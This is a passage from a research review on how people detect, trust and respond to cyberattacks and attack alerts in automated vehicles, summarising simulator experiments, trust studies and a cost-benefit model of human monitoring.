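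Warnings can also change how people drive between alerts. *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that lane-departure and forward-collision warnings led to 5.34 per cent more speeding and 5.65 per cent more hard braking. The speeding is consistent with reliance, since drivers may take more risks when they expect to be warned of danger. But blind-spot detection reduced speeding, so warning systems do not always make people less careful. The figures also do not separate false warnings from real ones.

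### Two experiments that separate false alerts from misses

In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people drove through a simulated suburb in a Level 3 car with automatic emergency braking. Each driver had a system that missed hazards, worked perfectly or reacted to hazards that were not there. Drivers with less sensitive systems were more vigilant, and they coped better when the system later failed in a potentially fatal situation. Higher levels of automation made drivers perform worse, whichever kind of error the system tended to make.

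The finding mainly concerns reliance. Drivers who had seen the system miss hazards had a reason to keep watching, which they needed to do when it failed. The failure was not a test of whether drivers who had experienced false alarms would ignore a genuine alert. Automatic braking also differs from an attack display because the car acts without the driver first having to decide whether to believe it.

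The samples were small, with about 16 people for each kind of system and fewer at each level of automation. Participants also had to monitor the system for failures, as a Level 2 driver would. Fu (2019), in *Human operator-autonomous vehicle interactions with system bias and transitions of control*, reported the same benefit from lower sensitivity. That dissertation varied the same two factors and probably describes the same research, so it is not clearly a replication. Fu also found that the severity of an initial failure did not seem to affect how well drivers dealt with a later one, which suggests that experiencing a severe failure may not keep a driver watchful.

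The case for making an attack detector less sensitive would have to rest on reducing false alerts, not on keeping drivers vigilant by missing more attacks. The simulated drivers could learn from misses because they experienced them within a short session. With CAD's published rates and one attack per 10,000 situations, a driver would encounter a missed attack about once in 118,000 situations, but a false alert about once in 33. Drivers would have plenty of chances to learn to doubt the alerts, but would almost never experience the misses that could teach them to keep watching when there is no alert.

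*Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) studied false and missed takeover requests with 74 university students, and analysed data from 70. Participants played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car during two drives of about 15 minutes each, with eight events such as deer or a construction zone ahead. For the control group, all eight takeover requests were valid. For the false-alert group, the second, third, fifth and sixth requests were false. For the miss group, the car failed to make a request at those same four points.

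Participants rated their trust in the car from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. The researchers used these ratings, along with questionnaires on personality, emotions and general trust in automation, to cluster participants into three groups. Trust tended to rise during the experiment among the 31 "believers", rose and fell with recent experience among the 23 "oscillators", and stayed low or fell among the 16 "disbelievers". Believers were less troubled by false requests, while disbelievers saw them as severe malfunctions.

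The type of error a person experienced was the most important predictor of their group. Used alone, it predicted the correct group for only 60 per cent of people, compared with 44 per cent if everyone was assumed to be a believer. The prediction is also partly circular, because the researchers had used the error condition as one of the 48 inputs to form the groups.

Both experiments suggest that people's responses depend on the kind of error they experience. The 2020 experiment examined vigilance and performance during a failure, whereas Avetisyan and colleagues measured stated trust and did not compare how well the three groups drove or watched the road. Lower trust after misses would be compatible with greater vigilance, so the later experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier one's main finding.

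The later experiment also cannot show how strong the cry-wolf effect would be for attack alerts. The researchers told participants in advance about the errors their car might make, which may have weakened the effect. A takeover request switched the automation off immediately, so drivers could not ignore it as they might a false attack alert. Half the requests in the false-alert group were true, a far higher share than one in 329.

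*Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) used the same pattern of eight requests to produce different levels of trust. The design relied on earlier research showing that both kinds of error reduce trust.

### When the person raises the false alarm

People can also raise false alarms without any alert. Their readiness to do so should depend on how common they believe attacks are. In signal detection theory, a person who wants to make as few errors as possible, and who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, should set the cut-off at

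c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the invented example near the start, people without a display had a d′ of 1.37. For them, the best cut-off is 0 if half of all clips contain an attack. If one in ten does, the best cut-off rises to 1.60, and a person using it would report only about 18 per cent of attacks. With one attack per 10,000 situations, it is 6.7, and the person would almost never report an attack. Since a missed attack is usually worse than a false alarm, a sensible driver would use a lower cut-off than this, but still a much higher one than a participant in a typical experiment.

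Telling people to look for attacks lowers the cut-off. A lower cut-off is reasonable in an experiment, because the researchers are about to stage an attack. A news story or a message from the manufacturer could have the same effect on ordinary drivers without making attacks any more common.

Ordinary faults then start to look like attacks because they produce the same symptoms. A car may brake on an empty road because somebody has fed it false data or because its sensor is dirty. A driver who has never heard of such attacks will probably blame the sensor, as most of the survey participants blamed the AI or the road. A driver who has just been reading about attacks can also think of that explanation, and may see nothing from the seat that contradicts it. If the driver pulls over and the problem goes away, they may never learn the cause, so they have no reason to be less suspicious next time.

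Suppose a driver encounters 200 harmless oddities over several years. At the invented example's original false-alarm rate of 0.30, they would mistake 60 of them for attacks. If a briefing made them as ready to say "attack" as people with Display A, whose false-alarm rate was 0.47, they would mistake 94, without becoming any better at telling attacks from faults.

Lanigan's truck experiment shows the benefit of a briefing but not its effect on false alarms. Every drive contained an attack, so the experiment could not test whether drivers would pull over for a harmless flickering light.

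The harm from an unnecessary response depends on where it happens. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* points out that needless braking on a railway might only cause delays. On a busy road, the driver behind may not stop in time. Taking over is also risky for a distracted driver. A driver who pulls over safely loses only a few minutes, but may then leave the automation off for the rest of the journey, even though it would have driven well.

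Car manufacturers and suppliers have raised similar concerns about a US rule requiring automatic emergency braking in all new vehicles by September 2029. In Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024), they argued that the rule's strict test requirements would lead to more mistaken activations. Companies that must meet a rule have an interest in calling it too strict, so their prediction is weak evidence of how often this would happen. However, a system that reacts to fainter signs of danger will also react to more things that are not dangerous.

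An attacker may want the car to stop needlessly. In one set of simulations by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, the attack made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be moving into the victim's path, and the victim's car braked needlessly in 75 per cent of scenarios. A driver who stops at every suspicion could cause the same disruption. Repeated false alerts could also help an attacker if they lead the driver to ignore the alert that accompanies a more serious attack.

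### Alerts that state how likely an attack is

A detector could give a graded alert instead of a yes or no. Weak evidence would produce "Attack possible", and strong evidence "Attack likely". The driver could then look up after the first message and respond immediately only to the second.

Suppose strong evidence appears in 60 per cent of attacks and in 0.01 per cent of attack-free situations, and that the rest of CAD's alerts are based on weak evidence. This split is invented, but the totals match those of the single alert.

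| Message, per million situations | Attack under way | No attack | Share with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alert for everything | 91.5 | 29,997 | 1 in 329 |
| "Attack likely" | 60 | 100 | 3 in 8 |
| "Attack possible" | 31.5 | 29,897 | 1 in 950 |
| No message | 8.5 | 969,903 | 1 in 114,000 |

The driver can now tell the more credible alerts from the rest, although the detector itself is no better. "Attack likely" would appear only 160 times in a million situations and would be right often enough to justify a prompt response. This might preserve compliance with the alerts that matter most, provided that drivers' experience of the weaker message doesn't affect how they treat the stronger one.

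Drivers would learn even faster to ignore the weaker message, "Attack possible", which would accompany almost a third of all attacks. Leaving it out would spare them nearly 30,000 interruptions, but they would then get no warning of those attacks.

The alert's wording also has to reflect the base rate. If half the recordings used to test this detector contained an attack, the strong evidence would be right 99.98 per cent of the time, and a display based on that test might announce a near-certain attack. On the road, with one attack per 10,000 situations, the same evidence would be right three times in eight. Even "likely" would then be too strong, and "Attack suspected, check the road" would be safer. Since nobody knows the real base rate, a precise percentage would give a false impression of accuracy.

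There is only indirect evidence that drivers would use graded attack alerts well. The Massachusetts warnings had two levels, but these described how serious the consequences were, not how likely an attack was. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants did not make the best use of a warning system's information, whether or not the warnings were valid. Drivers might likewise respond too much to "possible" or too little to "likely".

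Attackers could also try to exploit the grades. The small shifts in position that most defences missed in the 2026 tests would presumably produce weak evidence or none, even though the simulated cars still braked without cause. A driver who saw "Attack possible" could easily think the danger was small, when the wording meant only that the evidence was weak.

The car could use weak evidence without interrupting the driver. It could compare the suspicious reading with another sensor's or wait for a few more frames, and show a message only if the contradiction remained. The car could run these checks every time, but slowing down every time as a precaution would be too disruptive. At CAD's false-positive rate, it would slow for no reason in about one situation in 33.

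## How does an attack change people's trust in the vehicle?

An attack can reduce people's trust in the whole vehicle within minutes, whereas repeated false alerts gradually reduce their trust in a warning display. Most of the evidence on attacks consists of ratings of post-attack trust, which is how much people say they trust the vehicle after experiencing or watching an attack. People don't always act in line with these ratings.

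### How far trust falls

Alam and colleagues asked their 50 robotaxi passengers to rate their trust after each of three simulated rides through Coventry. Each ride lasted 10 to 12 minutes and was based on the same five-mile route. In one ride, nothing went wrong. In another, the car changed its route without permission and without telling the passenger. In the third, the tablet that showed the trip's progress froze and displayed a ransomware message demanding payment to resume the trip. The order of the rides varied between passengers.

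On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.42 after the normal ride, 2.79 after the route change and 2.62 after the ransomware. Trust was significantly lower after each attack than after the normal ride, but did not differ significantly between the two attacks. The paper gives two different F values for the overall test of trust, 31.74 in the text and 60.53 in a table, but either would be highly significant.

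Some other ratings fell further after the ransomware than after the route change. Perceived safety fell from 3.78 to 2.64 after the route change and to 2.29 after the ransomware, while willingness to use the service fell from 2.98 to 2.21 and 1.92, respectively. Alam and colleagues suggest that once an attack has damaged trust, a more severe one reduces it little further in the short term. But the two attacks also differed in how obvious they were and in what they affected, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of severity.

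The paper does not report how many passengers noticed the route change. The drop in trust suggests that many did, although false route guidance is usually hard to notice. Many passengers had already taken the same route in an earlier ride, so they could compare the two rides.

Trust fell more in online experiments led by Cardiff University. *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in the UK and one in Japan. Participants read a star-rated review of a driverless car called Vehicle X, then watched a video of it driving behind several buses. It overtook a bus when the road was clear and waited when it was not. During the fifth encounter with a bus, the dashboard flashed, its dials moved erratically and a warning beeped, but the car continued to obey the rules of the road. The researchers then told everyone that this was a cyberattack,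 so participants did not have to work it out themselves.

The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives ratings made after participants had also read how the company responded to the attack.

| Experiment | Trust in self-driving cars generally, at the start | Trust in Vehicle X after the review | Trust in Vehicle X at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First UK experiment (163 people) | 36.6 | 79.7 | 34.2 |
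| Second UK experiment (155 people) | 41.2 | 76.2 | 32.2 |
| Japan (155 people) | 47.9 | 65.8 | 35.7 |

Trust in Vehicle X fell by about 44 to 46 points in the UK and 30 in Japan. A favourable review had just raised participants' trust, and much of the fall reversed that increase. In the first UK experiment, their final trust in Vehicle X was about the same as their initial trust in self-driving cars in general. In the other two experiments, it was 9 and 12 points lower than that initial level. These comparisons are rough because the questions were not identical, but they suggest that participants would have had less trust to lose if the review had been less favourable.

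The review may also help explain the smaller fall in Japan. Japanese participants agreed less strongly than British participants that people can trust highly rated products more, and they trusted Vehicle X less after reading its ratings. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues instead emphasise cultural differences in how people judge organisations that fail. The experiments tested neither explanation directly.

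Participants also rated their trust after each encounter with a bus. They trusted the car less after it overtook the bus than after it waited, although it did both correctly. These ratings therefore reflect how risky a situation feels as well as whether the car has made a mistake. Trust was lowest immediately after the attack, before anyone knew how the company had responded.

The loss of trust did not clearly extend to other self-driving cars. In the first UK experiment, trust in self-driving cars in general rose slightly, from 36.6 to 41.1, perhaps because participants had just watched one handle several buses well. But their willingness to use a self-driving car fell from 49.8 to 42.6.

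Given the average willingness of 42.6 and standard deviation of 32.5 in the first UK experiment, at most about 37 per cent of participants can have chosen zero, the point labelled "Would not use". This does not support UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles*, which reports that most people tested would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack. The 2025 article is about a talk by one of the Cardiff researchers, and it also refers to emerging evidence from Australia, which may be different.

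In their Level 4 experiment, Ban and Jeon varied how busy people were and how serious an on-screen message was. People reported slightly more effort with the safety-related messages than with the trivial ones (33.0 compared with 30.2 on a workload questionnaire), but the experiment did not measure trust.

### Whether trust recovers

A single rating after an attack does not show how long the loss of trust lasts. Alam and colleagues varied the order of the rides, so some passengers took the normal ride after an attack. Comparing their ratings of that ride with those of passengers who took it first would have given a rough measure of how far trust recovers, but the paper does not report this comparison.

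Lim, Prendez and colleagues followed trust for longer in *The impact of cybersecurity attacks on human trust in autonomous vehicle operations*, a simulator study in the journal *Human Factors*. Their 40 participants experienced attacks with or without feedback. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, describing the study, write that trust fell sharply and recovered only partly when the car drove without errors again. Ban and Jeon's description also has trust remaining impaired after an attack-free drive. Neither account mentions a benefit from the feedback.

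Trust can reasonably recover slowly after an attack, because one good drive shows that the car can drive well but is weak evidence that an attacker couldn't interfere with it again. Suppose, using invented figures, that a passenger thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the car is still vulnerable, and that a vulnerable car would be attacked on one drive in 20. The passenger should still put the chance that it is vulnerable at about 49 per cent after one uneventful drive, and at about 26 per cent after 20. Evidence that the manufacturer had fixed the weakness could justify a much faster recovery.

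The Cardiff experiments instead varied what participants read about the company's response to the attack. Half read that the company had followed a recovery plan, isolated the incident, reported it promptly to the authorities, informed customers and offered compensation. The other half read that it had no plan and had done none of these things. The table shows average trust afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the first UK experiment, the figures are averages of the published group means.

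| Experiment | Vehicle, good response | Vehicle, poor response | Company, good response | Company, poor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First UK experiment | 43.5 | 24.5 | 47.7 | 18.2 |
| Second UK experiment | 37.6 | 26.4 | 37.7 | 20.1 |
| Japan | 43.6 | 27.5 | 48.2 | 27.0 |

Participants trusted both the vehicle and the company more when the company responded well than when it responded poorly, but even after a good response, their trust in the vehicle stayed far below its level before the attack. Every group learned something about the company's response, so the experiments can't show whether a good response restored trust, a poor one reduced it further, or both.

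The experiments also cannot show which part of the company's response mattered, because participants read about all four actions together. Some of the wording was also technical. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite research on data breaches in which delayed disclosure damaged trust more, and other work in which sincere apologies and promises about future conduct helped. Their own experiments did not test an apology. Participants also did not learn whether the company had removed the weakness in Vehicle X, which is what a passenger deciding whether to ride in it again would most need to know.

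The company's preparedness before the attack had a less consistent effect. The review gave Vehicle X a cybersecurity rating of 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars out of five. In the first experiment, the rating affected initial trust in the company but not in the car. Some participants did not understand what "cyber" meant, so the researchers added a definition for the later experiments. In those experiments, a higher rating increased initial trust in both the company and the car.

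Some of this effect remained immediately after the attack. In the later experiments, people who had seen the highest rating trusted the car about six points more than those who had seen the medium or lowest one. After everyone had read about the company's response, preparedness had no overall effect, but among those who had seen the lowest rating, British participants trusted the vehicle less (an average of 20) than Japanese participants did (37).

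*The Effects of Cyber Readiness and Response on Human Trust* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and Morgan, 2023), an earlier pilot, also found that the company's response mattered more consistently than its preparedness. It described its data from 54 people as an initial dataset and gave 163 as the number needed. The first UK experiment in the 2026 paper had exactly 163 usable participants. These may include people from the pilot, so it is unclear whether the experiment replicates the pilot's finding independently.

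### What people do after an attack

People's trust ratings don't always match their behaviour. In *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023), 37 of the 38 people recruited completed an experiment in a simulated Level 3 car. They took three 12-minute drives and worked on a paper word search while the car drove itself. They could take control at any time, but the car never prompted them to.

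In one drive, everything worked. In another, the car overtook without showing a turn signal on its screen or instrument panel, and did not report the failure. In the third, as the car began to overtake, a ransomware message on the central screen addressed the participant by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin. The automated driving was equally good in all three. The experiment therefore compares an obvious attack with a subtle malfunction, rather than two kinds of attack.

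Participants rated their trust after each drive, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the three drives. A longer trust questionnaire, completed before and after the experiment, showed no significant change either. Payre and colleagues nevertheless state in their discussion that trust ratings fell after both failures. They did find that people who took control rated their trust lower than people who did not. Since the ratings came after the drive, low trust may have led people to take over, or a difficult takeover may have lowered their trust.

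The 2023 paper found no difference, but it cites *How system failures and ransomwares affect drivers' trust and attitudes* (Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that cyberattacks reduce stated trust. The 2022 paper appears to describe the same experiment, so it is not independent evidence against the 2023 result.

The behavioural results point more clearly to a loss of trust. Nobody took control in the normal drive, but six people did after the missing turn signal and nine did after the ransomware. The difference between six and nine was not significant. Significantly fewer people went back to their word search after the ransomware (24) than after the missing signal (32).

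Each of these actions has more than one possible explanation. Only one of the six people who took over after the missing signal reported noticing that it was missing. The others were probably responding to something else, such as the overtaking manoeuvre. Someone who stopped the word search may have been watching the road because they distrusted the car, or may have been reading the ransom demand. Payre and colleagues suggest that some people dealt with the screen instead of taking control. Recording where people looked would help distinguish these explanations.

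*Under pressure* proposes using people's return to other tasks as a measure of trust. This would be less intrusive than repeated questions and closer to the behaviour that matters for safety. But the researchers did not record word-search scores after each drive, so they could not check how closely people's involvement in that task matched their stated trust.

Lim, Xu and Rajivan looked for other signs of trust in a simulator study with 40 participants and three drives, one of which included cyberattacks. They hypothesised that body posture, foot movements and use of the vehicle's controls would reflect trust. A foot hovering over the brake could suggest that a driver is ready to intervene, even if the driver gives the car a high trust rating. It could also be a habit from ordinary driving, so researchers would need to compare each person's movements before and after the attack.

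Ransomware significantly reduced trust ratings in the robotaxi but not in the Level 3 car, and the reason is unclear. The difference may be due to control, since Payre's drivers could take over at any time, while Alam's passengers had no steering wheel in front of them and were told to pay before the trip could resume. Payre and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Seet and colleagues suggesting that malfunctions mainly harm trust when they limit a driver's ability to avoid a bad outcome. The difference could also come from the samples, the questionnaires or the attacks' effects on the trip. No experiment has compared the same attack with and without the option to take control.

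### Whom people blame

People may continue to trust the car after an attack if they don't blame it for what happened, so trust could depend on the type of attack. If somebody tampers with a traffic light, passengers may blame the attacker or the road authority. If the car misreads an altered stop sign that any person could read, they may blame the carmaker for weak software. If the car suddenly steers out of its lane, they may blame the car entirely, even though somebody is interfering with it. If so, trust should fall least after an infrastructure attack, like the one on the traffic light, and most after an execution attack, like the one on the steering.

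How trust differs across the three types of attack is mostly conjecture. Ding and colleagues included all three in their work on alerts and explanations, but the experiments described here do not compare trust across them. The attacks in these experiments affected screens, dashboards and routes, and the results are mixed.

Payre and colleagues argue that people distinguish between a car's connected features and its driving. After the ransomware attack, 73 per cent of drivers let the car continue driving itself, apparently because they saw the screen as a separate problem. That fits the idea that trust depends on whether the driving seems faulty. But the attack in the Cardiff videos also affected only the dashboard, and trust in the vehicle fell by more than half in both UK experiments. Those participants had learned that the cause was a cyberattack, which may have led them to expect more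 serious problems.

The robotaxi results also do not clearly support the idea that apparent driving faults are the main influence on trust. If they were, an unauthorised route change, which affects where the car goes, should have reduced trust more than ransomware on a tablet, which does not necessarily affect how the car drives. Instead, average trust was slightly lower after the ransomware. However, the ransomware was more obvious, and some passengers could have thought the detour was a response to traffic.

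The Cardiff experiments measured blame only for the company. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that it was "most to blame" for the attack. In the first UK experiment, agreement averaged about 56 after a good response and 70 after a poor one. The averages were 57 and 71 in the second UK experiment, and 49 and 58 in Japan.

The description of the poor response also revealed that the company had no plan for dealing with an attack, so participants could reasonably infer that it had neglected security beforehand. That could explain this result, even though nothing a company does after an attack can have caused the attack. A fairer test of the response alone would describe the same preparation in every case and vary only what the company did afterwards.

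Marcinkiewicz and colleagues argue that the response affects blame largely through people's views of whether it was appropriate. This explanation is plausible, but their analysis does not establish it. In the first experiment, the effect almost disappeared when they adjusted for those views. However, participants had rated the good response at 70 to 75 out of 100 for appropriateness and the poor one at 8 to 14. Because the ratings follow the type of response so closely, adjusting for them leaves little of the original difference to detect. The ordinary coefficient is also reported as negative and the standardised one as positive, which must be an error because standardising a coefficient cannot change its sign.

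In the 2023 pilot, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues found early signs that people who placed more blame on the company trusted it less. This does not show that blame reduced trust. Reading about a poor response could have both increased blame and reduced trust, and someone who already distrusted carmakers might be quicker to blame one.

Researchers could test the conjecture by showing people the same car running the same red light and giving them different true accounts of the cause: a tampered signal, a misread signal or interference with the brakes. Participants would divide the blame between the attacker, the road authority and the carmaker, then rate their trust in the car. If blame explains the differences in trust, trust should be lowest among those who assign most of the blame to the car or its maker. A further ride would show whether those participants also watched the car more closely.

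### When high trust is a bad sign

Someone who sees a ransom demand on the entertainment screen after an attack, checks that the car is driving properly and continues to trust its driving may be right to do so. But someone who never noticed the attack could also report high trust. A driver who misses a failure entirely has no reason to trust the car less, so a rating taken afterwards would make the failure look harmless.

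Deciding fairly whether the car was to blame may not help a passenger predict what it will do next. If someone has turned a red light green, a car that drives through the junction has followed the signal correctly, and the passenger may not blame it. But unless the car has another way to check the signal, it will make the same mistake at the next tampered light. The passenger can reasonably excuse the car and still watch it more closely at traffic lights.

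A company's good response to an attack could also lead passengers to trust the vehicle too much and stop watching it. In the Cardiff experiments, people trusted the vehicle more when the company had handled the attack well. A good response is some evidence that the company will also fix the car, but reporting an incident and compensating customers do not make the car any harder to attack.

Too little trust can also be dangerous. In Payre and colleagues' experiment, the automation was working properly, so nobody needed to take over to keep the car on course. After the ransomware appeared, steering was about three times as variable for participants who took control as for those who let the car drive itself. One participant took over after seeing the ransom demand and crashed about four seconds later. A single crash is not enough to estimate the risk usefully, but it shows how an attack on a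 screen can lead to physical harm through the driver's reaction.

Distrust can also lead people to stop using the automation. Passengers in Alam's study were less willing to use the robotaxi service after either attack. Whether avoiding the service would make them safer depends on how likely another attack is and how they would travel instead. Someone who gives up a well-protected robotaxi to drive home tired may be worse off, but it may be sensible to stop using a car with a known, unrepaired weakness.

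After an attack, it would often be most useful for drivers to lose trust in the car only in the situations it handles badly. Suppose a driver passes 100 stop signs in a week, and the car misreads only the one with stickers on it. A driver who trusts the car as much as before will leave that error uncorrected. One who concludes that the car can't read stop signs will take over at all 100, 99 times needlessly. A driver who knows that stickers can cause the error, and spots them in time, will take over once.

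A general trust score can't reliably distinguish a driver who has moderate doubts about everything the car does from one who trusts it fully except near altered signs, because both could rate their trust at 60 out of 100. Researchers could instead ask people to rate their trust in particular situations, such as at a clean stop sign, at an altered one and during lane keeping on an open road. They could then compare each rating with how the car performs in that situation and how closely the person watches it.

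After an attack, a driver can put down a word search puzzle and watch the road more closely, but leave the automation on while it drives well. Researchers would conclude that this driver trusted the car if they counted only takeovers, but distrusted it if they counted returns to the puzzle.

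## When is human monitoring worth having?

A driver who puts a puzzle aside to watch the road might catch an attack, but might also brake for no reason. Whether monitoring is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are, how well the driver detects them, and how much harm missed attacks and false alarms cause.

### A break-even test

Let p be the base rate, h the person's hit rate and f their false-alarm rate. Let L be the harm that a timely hit prevents and C the cost of a needless intervention. In an average driving situation, a person who is watching prevents harm worth phL and causes costs of (1 − p)fC. Ignoring the effort of watching, monitoring pays when the first amount is larger than the second, which is when

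p/(1 − p) > fC/(hL)

Suppose h is 0.8, f is 0.05, and a timely hit prevents as much harm as 1,000 needless interventions would cause. The right-hand side is then 0.05/(0.8 × 1,000), or 1/16,000, so monitoring breaks even at about one attack in 16,000 situations. At the base rate of one in 10,000 assumed earlier, it would prevent more harm than it caused. If L were only 100 times C, the break-even point would be one in 1,600, and monitoring at that base rate would cause more harm than it prevented.

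These values are invented, and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 is high for a driver. At the 30 situations an hour assumed earlier, it means three needless interventions every two hours. A real driver would probably become more reluctant to say "attack". The table shows the effect of that reluctance when the driver's sensitivity stays at a d′ of 2.49 and L is 1,000 times C.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Break-even base rate | Net gain per million situations at 1 in 10,000 |
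|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.93 | 1 in 6,200 | −57,000C |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 1 in 16,000 | 30,000C |
| 0.015 | 0.62 | 1 in 42,000 | 47,000C |
| 0.001 | 0.27 | 1 in 273,000 | 26,000C |

The person most reluctant to report an attack misses nearly three quarters of them but is still worth having as a monitor when attacks are very rare. If one situation in 10,000 is an attack, however, someone with a false-alarm rate of 0.015 does more good. The test shows whether having a monitor is better than having none, but not how readily that person should report an attack.

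The test also leaves out ordinary faults. If a software bug makes the car miss an unaltered stop sign, a driver who suspects an attack and brakes has raised a false alarm but may have prevented a crash. Because the test counts only the benefit of catching attacks, it underestimates the value of watching the road.

### Late action, distrust and false alerts

A hit prevents the full harm L only if the person acts in time. If half of all hits come too late, the break-even attack rate in the first example doubles to one in 8,000 situations. At a rate of one in 10,000, monitoring is worth having only if at least about 63 per cent of hits are in time. Late braking can still make a collision less severe, so some late hits have partial value. Others do harm, as when the driver in the ransomware experiment took over from a car that was driving properly and crashed.

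How many attacks drivers detect in time depends on how long they have to take over. In Lanigan's truck experiment, drivers who had no information took about 30 seconds to react. Thirty seconds may be soon enough when an instrument panel fails and the brakes still work, but not when the car is about to run a stop sign.

Trust affects both h and f. A driver who trusts the car too much watches it less, reports fewer real attacks and raises fewer false alarms. A driver who has just experienced an attack may be more likely to suspect another. In the table, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.15 turns a gain into a loss, even though the driver is just as good at telling attacks from normal driving.

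Repeated false alerts can reduce the value of monitoring in two ways. If they lead a driver to ignore a random half of all suspicious events, h and f both halve, so the break-even point stays the same but monitoring does half as much good. If the driver instead hesitates before responding, fewer hits come in time, so attacks have to be more common for monitoring to be worthwhile.

### The person as a second check

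A person can also check a detector's alerts instead of monitoring without a detector. If people say "attack" after 80 per cent of true alerts and 20 per cent of false ones, their agreement with an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by four (0.8/0.2), and their disagreement divides the odds by four.

With CAD, the detector for shared sensor data described earlier, the odds that an alert is true are about 1 to 328 at the assumed base rate. They rise to 1 to 82 if the person agrees and fall to 1 to 1,311 if the person disagrees. Intervening is worthwhile when the odds are higher than C/L. If L is 1,000 times C, the alert alone justifies intervening, and the person is useful because their disagreement can prevent a needless response. If L is 100 times C, intervening is justified only if the person agrees with the alert.

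In a million situations, 100 of them attacks, a car that acted on every CAD alert would intervene needlessly 29,997 times. If it acted only when the person agreed, it would intervene needlessly 5,999 times but miss about 18 more attacks.

The odds rise this much only if people use evidence that the detector lacks, such as the plain meaning of a sign or knowledge of the usual route. A person who says "attack" whenever an alert appears adds no information, because they agree with every alert, true or false. People can also make the same mistake as the detector. For example, if a stop sign has been officially removed but an out-of-date map still shows it, both may mistake the removal for tampering.

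Accuracy in ordinary clips is a poor guide to how well people check alerts, because false alerts may come mostly from situations that look odd. Researchers would have to measure people's answers after true and false alerts separately. They could also ask some participants to judge the scene before the alert appears, which would show how much the alert changes their judgment.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Integrate Reconstruction Networks and Adaptive Artificial Intelligence Models to Mitigate V2X Transmission* (2026) recommends using roadside equipment to independently verify how vehicles behave. A sensor at a junction is a more independent check than a passenger who looks only at the car's display, because the sensor does not rely on the car's cameras or software.

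### Watching for something that almost never happens

Vigilance, the ability to keep looking for rare events, tends to decline with time. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee and colleagues had people monitor the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. As the drive went on, participants detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they detected. They also found the monitoring demanding and stressful, even though they had little to do.

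A follow-up asked 60 licensed drivers to look for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions or were intruding into their lane. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that the drivers' accuracy fell by between 7 and 21 per cent over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, their accuracy was at best about 88 per cent.

In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen tried to slow the decline in monitoring performance. Their 117 participants, mostly about 20 years old, watched a 45-minute video of a Level 2 drive and responded when an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line. Over time, they responded more slowly and detected fewer hazards. Their sensitivity also fell, and their response bias shifted. The decline was smaller with occasional general-knowledge questions than with no questions or with questions that made participants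 scan the road.

Two theories of why people lose vigilance may explain why questions about the road helped less. One is that people have too little to do, and the other is that constant monitoring uses up their attention. General-knowledge questions relieve boredom without competing for the driver's visual attention. Mishler and Chen concluded that both theories explain part of the decline. A display that kept prompting drivers to check for altered signs might therefore use up some of the attention it was meant to support.

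McWilliams and Ward (2021) write in their review *Underload on the Road* that performance on vigilance tasks falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. Most of a long journey would therefore come after the drop. The 20 papers in their table used drives of an hour or less. At the rates assumed here, a driver would meet one attack in about 333 hours of driving, or 500 trips of 40 minutes. No experiment has come close to reproducing that rate.

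Monitoring could still be worth having after a moderate drop in vigilance. If h fell from 0.8 to 0.6 and f stayed at 0.05, the break-even point would move from one attack in 16,000 situations to one in 12,000. But participants in these experiments knew what the hazard looked like and were expecting it. A driver on the 500th uneventful trip has neither advantage, so their hit rate could be much lower.

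Researchers disagree about how far laboratory results apply to real roads. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the tasks behind the classic vigilance decrement and those in published driving experiments, and major differences between simulator and on-road studies. These differences make the size of the decline on real roads uncertain, but they do not suggest that people watch well for events that almost never happen. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) found that drivers' vigilance declines more severely during automated driving than during manual driving.

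### Who can notice an attack and do something about it

The value of monitoring also depends on who is watching.

| Person | What they can see | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | The road, the display and the car's movements | Brake or steer at once | Attention fades |
| Level 3 fallback user | The same, but only when they look up | Take over after getting ready | The attack may not trigger a takeover request |
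| Level 4 passenger | The road and the trip display, if they choose to look | Ask the vehicle to stop or call the company | Usually no driving controls |
| Remote operator | Video and data sent by the vehicle | Send commands, or drive remotely in some systems | An attacker may alter the video, and the network adds delay |

The Level 2 driver is the best placed of the four, because they must watch the road anyway and can brake immediately. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement*, note that partial automation is expected to turn the driver into a supervisor, and they cite preliminary crash data suggesting that drivers using these systems may disengage more often than when driving manually.

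A person who is reading when a Level 3 car misses an altered sign is using the system as intended, so a low hit rate at this level does not indicate carelessness. A tired person may miss the problem even after looking up. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports a test-track experiment that recorded brain activity.

A Level 4 passenger may notice a wrong turn or a missed sign, but reporting it by phone will seldom prevent a crash a few seconds away. Reports are more useful in slower attacks, such as a false route or a ransom demand. Fan He at the University of Waterloo is studying how passengers could recognise attacks and get timely help from cybersecurity experts. An expert would have the vehicle's data and the passenger could see the road, so they could check for attacks better together than either could alone.

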